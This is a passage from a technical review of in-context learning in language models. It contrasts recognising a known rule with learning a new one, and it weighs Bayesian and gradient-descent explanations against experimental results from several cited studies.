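Format may also explain some of the differences between models of similar size. Bakalova and colleagues gave their tab-separated prompts to six other models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights. After ten examples, scores on capitals ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. A small Llama 3 model scored lowest, and it also scored only 0.63 on past tenses and 0.71 on capitalising words. Poor knowledge of geography can't explain the capitalising score. The low scores on all three tasks could come from the tabs and line breaks, or from a general weakness in using examples.

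Model size made little difference to accuracy. With three examples, the Gemma-2 model with 2 billion weights scored 0.96 on past tenses and 0.90 on capitals, while the one with 27 billion scored 1.00 and 0.91. These tasks are too easy to show much of what a larger model gains, since the smallest Gemma-2 was already near the top of the scale. Among the six other small models, SmolLM2 scored 0.91 on capitals with ten examples, slightly above the largest Gemma-2.

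## Recognising a known rule and learning a new one

LLaMA-7B needed one example to do well on capital cities, a rule it had learned in pretraining, but more than seven on the string-length rule, which was new to it. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) use "task recognition" for picking out a known rule and "task learning" for acquiring a new one, and they designed prompts to measure each separately.

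### Definitions and three kinds of prompt

Pan and colleagues define task recognition as identifying the mapping from the inputs and the outputs taken as two separate lists, without using the information about which output belongs to which input. For a model that does only this,

P(answer | query, pairs) = P(answer | query, list of inputs, list of outputs)

Shuffling the pairs would not change the answer of a model that only recognises a known rule. The prompt "France → Nairobi, Kenya → Lima, Peru → Paris" contains the same countries and cities as the correct prompt, and a reader who knows some geography could still guess that the task is capitals. In task learning, the model uses the pairs to learn a mapping it did not see in pretraining, so it has to use which output is paired with which input.

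Some cases fit neither definition. The prompts "big → large, small → little" and "big → little, small → large" have the same inputs and outputs, but the first shows synonyms and the second antonyms. A model that distinguishes them is using the pairing, which the formula doesn't allow. It isn't learning a new mapping either, because it had already learned both relations. Much of what a model does with word pairs probably fits neither definition, but it counts as task recognition in the wider sense of identifying a known rule by any means.

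Pan and colleagues worked with 16 classification datasets, in which the input is a text and the output is one of a few labels. For film reviews, the labels might be "positive" and "negative". They compared three conditions:

- True labels: each example has its correct label, so a model can use both abilities.
- Random labels: each example has a label drawn at random from the same set, so only recognition can help.
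- Abstract labels: a number, letter or symbol replaces each label, and the template contains no words that describe the task. The model has to learn from the pairs which symbol stands for which class.

They drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt, because they found that even "0" leans towards "negative" in a pretrained model.

The models were from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and had between 350 million and 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts went from 8 to 32 examples. Even the smallest models scored above chance, by about ten points for GPT-3 and five for OPT. With abstract labels, small models did about equally badly with any number of examples, but large models improved steeply as the number increased. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with true ones. The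 largest LLaMA also improved, but stayed below its true-label score.

Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on natural language inference, a harder task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment. Pan and colleagues conclude that small models can recognise a known rule and that this ability improves little with scale, while the ability to learn a new rule appears in large models and improves with more examples.

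### How much do wrong labels matter?

The random-label condition comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

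Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, because about half of random labels are correct when there are only two options. In three of the four settings they report, the examples still gave at least 92% of their usual benefit. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, performance fell by nearly ten points.

Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the examples lacked either inputs or labels, the models performed about as well as with no examples. The models evidently picked up from the examples what the texts were like, which labels were available, and that a label should follow each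 text. Min and colleagues write that, on a strict definition of learning, these models do not learn new tasks from the prompt.

Later experiments limit this conclusion considerably. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the right label. Llama 2 70B gave the right label a lower probability on all nine tasks when the examples had random labels. They give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: accuracy is a less sensitive measure than probability, the harm from random labels grows beyond 16 examples, only one of the models had more than 20 billion weights, and on some tasks the models were close to guessing anyway. Pan and colleagues also found that the gap between true and random labels widened with model size. Even in the original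 experiments, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a dataset of financial news.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models identify who wrote each one. All the Llama 2 models did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. Training may have given the models a general concept of identifying an author, but it could not have included how these two people write to each other. This is the clearest evidence here that models can learn something from the pairs.

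A further test swaps the labels, so that positive reviews are marked "negative" and the reverse. A model that follows the examples should score badly against the ordinary labels. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were swapped, so it was mostly following the new mapping. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. Instruction tuning, which is further training on written instructions, made models less likely to switch. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while that of its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

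Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to override old associations to model size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even two models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned swapped labels, so size can't be the whole explanation. Large models also don't override old associations completely. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, models remained less certain with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, even with the longest prompt the model could take. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than swapped ones, as one would expect if the old association competes with the examples.

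### Shuffled pairs in the word tasks

Min and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that correct outputs might be unnecessary in open-ended tasks too. Results on the word tasks suggest otherwise. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, the shuffled-pair prompt corresponds to the random-label condition. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitals, past tenses, plurals, capitalising a word, and translating English into French.

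| Model | No examples | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 8.2% | 52.3% |

The score with correct pairs is always 100% because Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the model got right after ten examples. Compared with no examples, shuffled examples raise GPT-J's score by about 34 points, and correctly paired examples raise it by another 61.

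The 34 points come from information that remains after the shuffling. The prompt still shows that a single word should follow the query, and what kind of word it should be. Knowing that the answer is a city is often enough to get the capital right. In the past-tense task, the outputs are all past-tense verbs, and the only past-tense verb with an obvious connection to "walk" is "walked". French words paired with English ones suggest translation, even when the pairs are mismatched.

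The relation is harder to recover from shuffled examples, particularly for antonyms. In "hot → down, up → small, big → cold", every word's opposite is in the prompt, so a very careful reader could still work out the task, but a model that uses only the kind of word to produce would have little evidence of it. Shuffling therefore probably hurts antonyms more than capitals, a difference that the average over six tasks can't show.

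The 61 points may exaggerate how much a model gains from seeing the relation. The selection of queries favours the ten-shot prompts, because a query that GPT-J got right with one set of ten examples counts in full, even though it might have missed it with another. Shuffled pairs can also lower accuracy because, as Kossen and colleagues point out, a capable model might notice that the answers are random and imitate that. It would then name an arbitrary city for Japan, even though it knew the right one and had correctly guessed the topic. When Todd and colleagues injected a function vector into the shuffled prompts, GPT-J's accuracy rose to 90.8%, so the model was able to give most of the missing answers.

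Even so, the gap is far larger than the few points that Min and colleagues measured, and selection can hardly explain all of it. One reason must be that their labels nearly identify the task. A model that sees "positive" and "negative" after film reviews has little left to infer, whereas a list of adjectives is compatible with many relations. The shuffled-pair score is therefore best read as a lower limit on recognition in word tasks, because it leaves out every case in which the model knew the rule but needed correctly paired examples to identify it.

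### Separate attention heads

If recognition and learning are different abilities, different parts of the model might carry them out. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in one or the other. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, as identifying the set of possible labels.

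Their method uses the vectors by which a model turns its final state into next-token probabilities. Every token in the vocabulary has one, and the more closely the final state lines up with a token's vector, the more probable that token becomes. The vectors for the labels together span a small subspace of the residual stream. If a is a head's output at the last token, w(y) is the vector for label y, and P is the projection onto this subspace, the two scores are

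recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (w(correct) − w(y′)), divided by ‖P a‖

A head with a high recognition score makes the model more likely to output any of the labels, while a head with a high learning score makes the correct label more likely relative to the others.

Yang, Cho and Inoue then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. Disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers in the label set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced that share by about ten points but lowered accuracy by about 30 points, which left the model choosing among the labels roughly at random.

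They checked the result by changing the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the prompt had no usable mapping, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, disabling the original recognition heads did much less harm than before.

The experiments are good evidence that choosing the set of answers and choosing within it depend on different heads. It is less clear whether the second group, the learning heads, learn anything from the examples. Llama 3 could already tell positive reviews from negative ones before it was given the prompt. The learning heads also attend mostly to the query, whereas the recognition heads attend more to the labels of the examples. A component that applied a mapping the model had already learned would behave in much the same way, so "heads that choose the answer" might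 be a safer name.

In classification, injecting the summed output of the recognition heads into a prompt without examples raised accuracy to roughly the level that examples would have given, and the output of the learning heads helped less. To test open-ended generation, Yang, Cho and Inoue asked for short film reviews with a given sentiment and had another language model rate them for sentiment and coherence. The learning heads' output helped more than the recognition heads' output in this test. A review has no fixed set of possible answers, so steering the model towards such a set achieves little.

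Capitals and antonyms fall between these cases. Each answer is a single word, but there may be hundreds of possible answers, and the examples usually don't include the right one. A model that favoured city names would do better on capitals, but favouring adjectives would hardly help it find an antonym.

### Competition during pretraining

The two abilities may also interfere with each other during training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied models with published intermediate versions, including the Pythia family, OLMo-7B and MiniCPM-2B. For each model, it measured the accuracy of 16 intermediate versions and the final one, with random labels and with abstract labels.

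They say that recognition and learning compete when one score rises and the other falls between two successive versions, each by more than one point. The intensity of the competition is the loss divided by the gain. For example, if recognition rises by two points while learning falls by three, the intensity is 1.5.

All the models showed some competition, and in some models it occurred in more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition on average tended to end up worse at ordinary in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, competition began earlier in larger models but was less intense on average. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room for each ability to have its own resources. Competition appeared later in models trained on more data.

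"Competition" is a strong word for this evidence. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The correlation is based on at most eleven models, and with so few, one this large could arise by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. Ordinary in-context learning improved in 78% of MiniCPM-2B's competitive intervals, so competition during training does not necessarily mean that ordinary in-context learning gets worse.

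Wang, Tang and colleagues combined the predictions of two model versions from training, one that was best at recognition and one that was best at learning. Combined this way, two small models beat a single model more than twice their total size. This further suggests that the two abilities peak at different times in training, although combining models often raises accuracy for other reasons.

### Rules that are hard to classify

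Swapping the labels on film reviews creates a new rule, but reversing the word pairs does not. Reversed antonyms follow the same rule as before, since the relation runs both ways. With reversed capitals, the task is to name the country a city belongs to, and with reversed past tenses, it is to give the present. Both relations occur in pretraining data, so GPT-2's low score on past-to-present prompts in Jhingran's tests was a failure of recognition in the wide sense.

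Another approach is to invent the facts. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. Combining countries with false capitals gave 62,992 prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) extends the design by adding false pairs about other countries as surrounding text.

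This is a good test of whether a model follows the prompt over what it learned in training, but a poor test of task learning, because the model only has to copy the word "London" and the rule is still "capital of". Researchers also cannot turn the invented facts into a few-shot test. If the examples pair France with Nairobi and Kenya with Lima, they don't determine what should go with Japan.

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, avoid this problem with a made-up word, "bnik". Its hidden meaning might be "fewer than 5" or "between 5 and 10". Their prompts give 20 examples of its use, ten with the answer yes and ten with the answer no, and the model must then judge a new case. In one example, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and the answer to whether she has "bnik of the apples" is yes. Since "bnik" means nothing outside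 the prompt, the model has to work out its meaning from the examples.

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld measured the complexity of a meaning by the number of operators in its shortest formula, such as "greater than", "and" and "times". "Fewer than 5" needs one, and "between 5 and 10" needs three. As complexity rose from one operator to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B, where guessing would score 50%. The models clearly learn a lot from the examples, but they may not learn the exact meaning, because a simpler rule that agrees with it in most cases would also score well. The researchers discarded meanings that almost coincided with simpler ones, but the models could still be using rougher approximations.

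It is also unclear whether "bnik" requires only learning. The word is new, but "fewer than 5" is a familiar idea, and a model could solve the task by recognising that idea and attaching the new word to it. Simple meanings are presumably also more common in ordinary text, so either learning or recognition could explain the fall in accuracy. The same doubt applies to abstract labels. Pan and colleagues concede that their models may map the symbols back onto concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning would be an advanced form of recognition.

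A similar dispute concerns reasoning. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that language models did substantially worse on unfamiliar variants of 11 tasks, and took this as a sign that the models had fitted themselves to the usual versions. It also notes that success on a variant can be ambiguous, because a model that has memorised a logic problem about dogs could solve one about headphones by translating it back into the original. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied to related criticism with evidence that models can solve letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. Neither result settles how much of a solution is new, since a model may be applying a familiar method to unfamiliar material.

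### A matter of degree

The experiments make the distinction between recognising a known rule and learning a new one look sharper than it is. A model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones only has to learn from abstract labels whether 0 stands for negative or positive. To recognise the capitals task, a model has to pick one relation out of all those it knows between words. If it knows a thousand, the prompt has to narrow down a thousand options instead of two. By this measure, the "learning" task needs less information from the prompt than the "recognition" task. Capitals are easier because the model has already learned the whole mapping in pretraining, which also made it a likely candidate.

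The evidence from inside models is also mixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies one set of circuits that estimates statistics directly from the prompt, and another that condenses the prompt into a representation of the task and then decodes it. This supports the distinction between recognising a known rule and learning a new one. But the second set, which recognises known tasks, could also generalise to new ones, though under stricter conditions than the first.

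It seems more useful to ask how much of a rule a model already knows and how much it must learn from the examples. Liu and colleagues take a step in this direction by asking which components of a concept a model recovers, instead of whether it recovers the task. For example, a rule might map each country to the capital of the next country in the alphabet, as in "France → Libreville, Peru → Manila, Japan →". Both parts of this rule are familiar, but the combination probably isn't. The correct answer is "Amman", the capital of Jordan. A model that answered "Tokyo" would have recognised that the rule involves capitals but missed the step to the next country.

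## Task inference as Bayesian updating

When a model already knows many rules, it has to work out which of them the prompt follows. Bayesian updating is a standard method for this kind of problem. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Several research groups argue that in-context learning amounts to something like this, with tasks as the hypotheses and examples as the evidence.

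### Why next-word prediction might lead to Bayesian inference

The argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining text comes from many underlying concepts, such as biographies, recipes or tables of capitals, and the concept behind a document affects which words follow which.
2. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far.
3. The examples in a few-shot prompt are evidence about a concept in the same way.

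If all three hold, the model should answer as if it had weighed each task by how common it was in pretraining and how well it fits the examples.

If documents come from a mixture of concepts, the correct probability for the next word is the average of the concepts' predictions, weighted by each concept's posterior probability. A model that has learned the correct probabilities will therefore agree with Bayes' rule, whatever it computes internally. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal make this point in *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference* about a model with unlimited training data and computing power. They also trained transformers on inputs and outputs from several families of mathematical functions. Where they could calculate the Bayesian answer, the high-capacity transformers came close to it. Real language models have limited data and computing power, so how closely they follow Bayes' rule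 has to be measured.

### A theory tested on artificial text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) develops the argument for a simplified kind of text. Its example prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was". Wikipedia biographies typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned this pattern can infer it from the prompt and continue with "Polish".

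In this theory, each training document comes from one concept, and each concept is a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving at random through unseen states that each produce a token. For a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The concept determines how likely each state is to follow another, so two concepts can share a vocabulary and still produce different patterns.

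By this standard, a few-shot prompt is strange text. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, but the prompt jumps to Mahatma Gandhi. Such jumps are unlikely under the concept behind the prompt, so they add noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still wins if each example contains more signal than the jumps add noise:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, for every θ other than θ*

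Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt and θ is any other concept. KLⱼ, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse, on average, θ predicts the jth token of an example than θ* does. The sum covers all the tokens in one example. The two ε terms bound the error from the way each example starts and from the separator before it. When the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, and the model's top answer becomes the best one possible.

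Longer examples usually contain more evidence about which concept applies. If some concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the model may never distinguish them, but they also lead to similar answers. The upper bound on the extra error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of tokens in an example.

Word pairs are about as short as examples can be, but a few tokens may be enough to identify the rule. "Kenya → Nairobi" is strong evidence because few relations make "Nairobi" at all likely after "Kenya". The jumps from one example to the next may also do less harm in the capitals task, since lists of countries and their capitals are common in ordinary text.

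To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context Learning). Its 1,000 documents contain about 10 million tokens and are drawn from five concepts. They made versions with vocabularies of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, and trained small transformers and LSTMs on them. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and has no attention heads. The test prompts had up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

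Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples didn't help when the training data came from a single concept, or when it had random transitions, which exposed the model to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but gave documents no lasting pattern. These two controls are good evidence that a mixture of concepts in the training data can produce in-context learning.

The theory assumes the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, but some of the results depend on factors the theory leaves out. With the 50-token vocabulary and the longest prompts, a 12-layer transformer got 81% right and an LSTM got 96%, although the transformer was slightly better at predicting ordinary documents. So how well a model predicts its training text doesn't fully determine how well it learns from a prompt.

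A more serious problem is that in-context learning failed on GINC when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data. Large language models can do better, as Kossen and colleagues showed with their test on private messages. The Stanford AI Lab describes an invented task that GPT-3 learned almost perfectly, with pairings such as sports with animals and vegetables with sports. The lab suggests that a concept may combine several parts, such as a format, a topic and an operation like swapping labels. A model could then infer a new combination of parts it had seen separately.

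*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also extends the theory, reporting that trained models in three artificial settings behaved like a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. One predictor covers only the training tasks, while the other covers the whole family from which those tasks came. A model that gives weight to the broader predictor can handle a task it wasn't trained on. GINC training used only five concepts, so it may have put little pressure on models to learn the broader family.

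### The curve that Bayes' rule predicts

For a list of candidate tasks, Bayes' rule is

P(T | D) = P(D | T) ρ(T) / Σ P(D | T′) ρ(T′)

D stands for the examples, ρ(T) is the prior probability of task T, and P(D | T) is the probability of the examples if T is the task. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate tasks. If an example is equally likely under two tasks, it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

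Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used this rule to derive a formula for how performance should improve with more examples. In its practical form, it groups all the wrong tasks together:

expected probability = [(P₊)^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + (P₋)^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [(P₊)^(Kn) ρ₊ + (P₋)^(Kn) ρ₋]

The expected probability is the probability that the model gives, on average, to the correct next example. In a word task, we can read it as the probability of the right answer. The other symbols are:

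- n, the number of examples in the prompt
- P₊, the probability of a correct example if the model has the right task
- P₋, the probability of the same example under the wrong tasks
- ρ₊ and ρ₋, the prior probabilities of the right task and the wrong ones
- K, the efficiency of learning, which scales how much evidence the model takes from each example

Suppose that P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.1, ρ₊ = 0.02, ρ₋ = 0.98 and K = 1. The model initially assigns the right task a low probability, but each example is eight times as probable under the right task as under the alternatives.

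| Examples | Odds on the right task | Posterior for the right task | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 8 to 49 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 64 to 49 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 512 to 49 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4,096 to 49 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Each example multiplies the odds by eight. The first has little visible effect because the odds start low, and the right task still has a posterior of only 0.14 after it. The second example raises the odds above even, and the expected probability rises by 0.30. By the fourth example, the posterior is close to 1, so further examples can add very little. The curve levels off at 0.8, the value of P₊, because a model that has identified the task still makes mistakes when applying it.

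The same formula has a simpler form:

expected probability = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋) × P(right task | examples)

This is close to the earlier approximation R(n) × A, with P₊ as A and the posterior as R(n), but it also counts correct answers that come from a wrong task.

The prior matters less than one might expect. If the right task were a hundred times less likely at the start, the model would need only about two more examples to reach the same posterior, but halving K would double the number needed.

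If each example multiplied the odds of the correct rule by eight, ten examples would multiply them by about a billion, enough to overcome even a very low prior. A low prior is therefore a poor explanation for a model that still does badly after many examples, as GPT-2 did in Jhingran's past-to-present test. More likely, GPT-2 updated very little on each pair.

### How well the formula fits

Arora and colleagues generated their own GINC data, trained transformers of several sizes on it, and fitted the Bayesian formula to the resulting curves. They compared the Bayesian formula with three that don't come from Bayes' rule: a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. The table shows each formula's average error as a fraction of the mean value.

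| Formula | Fitted to all points | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 |

All four formulas fit the whole curve about equally well, though the Bayesian formula had a slightly larger error than the others. It had the smallest error when predicting the rest of a curve from the beginning. Its fitted values also made sense. The priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, because the documents came equally from five concepts, and K generally increased with the length of the examples.

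The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage on seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families. Its average error across a mix of tasks, including two reasoning benchmarks, was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Only the difference from the logistic curve was statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

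The shape of the curve is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. With two groups of tasks, the posterior is an S-shaped function of the number of examples. But a transformer's last step converts scores to probabilities, so the same shape would result if each example just added a fixed amount to the right answer's score.

### Examples that carry different amounts of evidence

The formula assumes that all examples are equally informative, but in a real prompt some pairs reveal much more than others. Suppose that half of the examples multiply the odds by 64 and the other half don't change them. The average log evidence per example is the same as in the worked curve, but the average posterior for the right task over many random prompts is 0.29 after one example instead of 0.14, and 0.83 after four instead of 0.99. The average curve rises earlier and levels off more slowly, so fitting the formula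 to it would give the wrong values for the prior and K, even if the model followed Bayes' rule exactly in every prompt.

Language models may not give equal weight even to similar examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bayesian model to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. Their model's predictions of the S-shaped curves in held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual results. In their model, the evidence from n examples grows with n^(1−α) instead of n, so each new example counts for less than the one before. If α were 0.5, four examples would provide only twice as much evidence as one.

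This discounting can be consistent with Bayes' rule, even though the rule gives every independent example its full weight. A Bayesian learner would discount later examples if it suspected that they partly repeated earlier ones, as neighbouring sentences in ordinary text often do.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy, whatever its priors.

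Suppose a model receives the results of 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next flip. It then generates 25 more flips itself and predicts the one after that. The prediction may go up or down in a single run, but it should still average 0.6 over many runs, because flips that the model made up contain no new information about the coin. As a formula, for every k,

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

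Here Zᵢ is the ith observation, and the model has received only the observations up to Zₙ. The property holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference to their probability. According to de Finetti's theorem, predictions for exchangeable data always have the form of Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, such as the bias of a coin. A model that violates the martingale property on such data therefore cannot be an exact Bayesian learner that treats the data as exchangeable.

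Falck and colleagues tested whether a model's average prediction stays the same as it generates more data, whether later values are related to earlier ones in a stable way, and whether the model's uncertainty about the hidden quantity shrinks at the expected rate as it receives more real data. The tests used coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

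On coin flips, most models passed when they received 50 flips and generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Violations were more common when the models generated 100. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the real data increased. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

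Small errors could account for some of the failures on long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this problem and kept most of their sequences short because of it. A word task requires only one answer after a handful of given examples, so it is not very similar to generating a long sequence.

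Language models' answers depend on the order of the examples, whereas a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as exchangeable should give the same answer in any order. Even on GINC, rearranging the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian inference over unordered examples, but Xie and colleagues' theory is about documents, where order matters. Swapping two sentences in a biography, for instance, usually makes the text less probable. Even an ideal predictor of documents might therefore be somewhat sensitive to the order of examples in a short prompt. This defence makes the Bayesian account harder to refute, because almost any order effect could be explained by assuming a suitable prior over documents.

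### How far models depart from Bayes' rule

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, and measure how much the departures worsen predictions. They use the extra log loss per prediction, in bits, compared with the Bayesian answer. For scale, a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

After sequences of 256 zeros and ones, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed in a small uniform probability to avoid extreme penalties. They also compared the models with a simple method that predicts each symbol at the rate it has appeared so far. After a single 1, this method gives 0 no chance. The Qwen models gave some probability to symbols that had not yet appeared, as a Bayesian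 learner would, and they differed most from the simple method when there was little data.

This is a fair reply to the martingale test, but the closest agreement comes after far more examples than word tasks usually have, which is ten or fewer. When the 7-billion-weight model predicted numbers from numerical pairs, its excess loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

Early predictions were also the least stable in *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Adding five separately sampled answers to the prompt removed most of the initial drift. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it. In this setting, the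 violations seem mostly temporary, whereas Falck and colleagues found more of them in longer sequences. However, Falck and colleagues' models started with dozens of observations, while Llama started with only the question.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task further from ordinary text. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's choices depend on hidden weights for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant only about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 84% after fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, but only to 69% after fine-tuning on the user's actual choices.

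Pretraining evidently had not given Gemma a general ability to update on evidence in a prompt. This is compatible with the original argument, which predicts Bayesian inference only about concepts that help a model predict its training text. Those concepts include "capital of", but probably not the numerical weights a stranger gives to stops and departure times.

### Gradient descent as a rival account

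Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. According to a rival account, a transformer does something equivalent with the examples in its prompt, although its weights stay fixed.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that a simplified attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent on a linear model. If the linear model's weights start at zero, one step gives this prediction for the query:

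prediction = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

N is the number of examples, η is the step size, and xᵢ · x_q measures the similarity between an example's input and the query. The prediction is a sum of the examples' outputs, with more weight on examples that resemble the query. An attention head also computes a weighted sum over earlier positions, which makes the equivalence less surprising.

This version can't explain the capitals task on its own. A weighted sum of the vectors for Paris, Nairobi and Lima is unlikely to give the vector for Tokyo, so the fact must come from the pretrained weights. In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed a stronger version, in which examples in a prompt act on the whole language model much as fine-tuning would, so stored facts would remain available. As evidence, they reported that prompting and fine-tuning changed a model's internal states in similar directions.

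Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt, and reported the results in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They used a corrected measure of how similar the changes in attention output are in direction, where 1 means identical. Across five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 and the untrained one between 0.04 and 0.18. The trained model did better on some datasets when they compared changes in where the model attends, but overall the reported similarity is poor evidence for the theory.

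Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts a layer using error signals from later ones. They tried a version of gradient descent without these signals, and it matched prompting better on most of their measures. The average similarity of attention output rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

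*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning by giving LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Prompting usually gave higher accuracy. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. The order of examples affects prompting but not a gradient-descent step that uses all of them at once, so order effects are as much of a problem for the gradient-descent account as for exact Bayesian inference.

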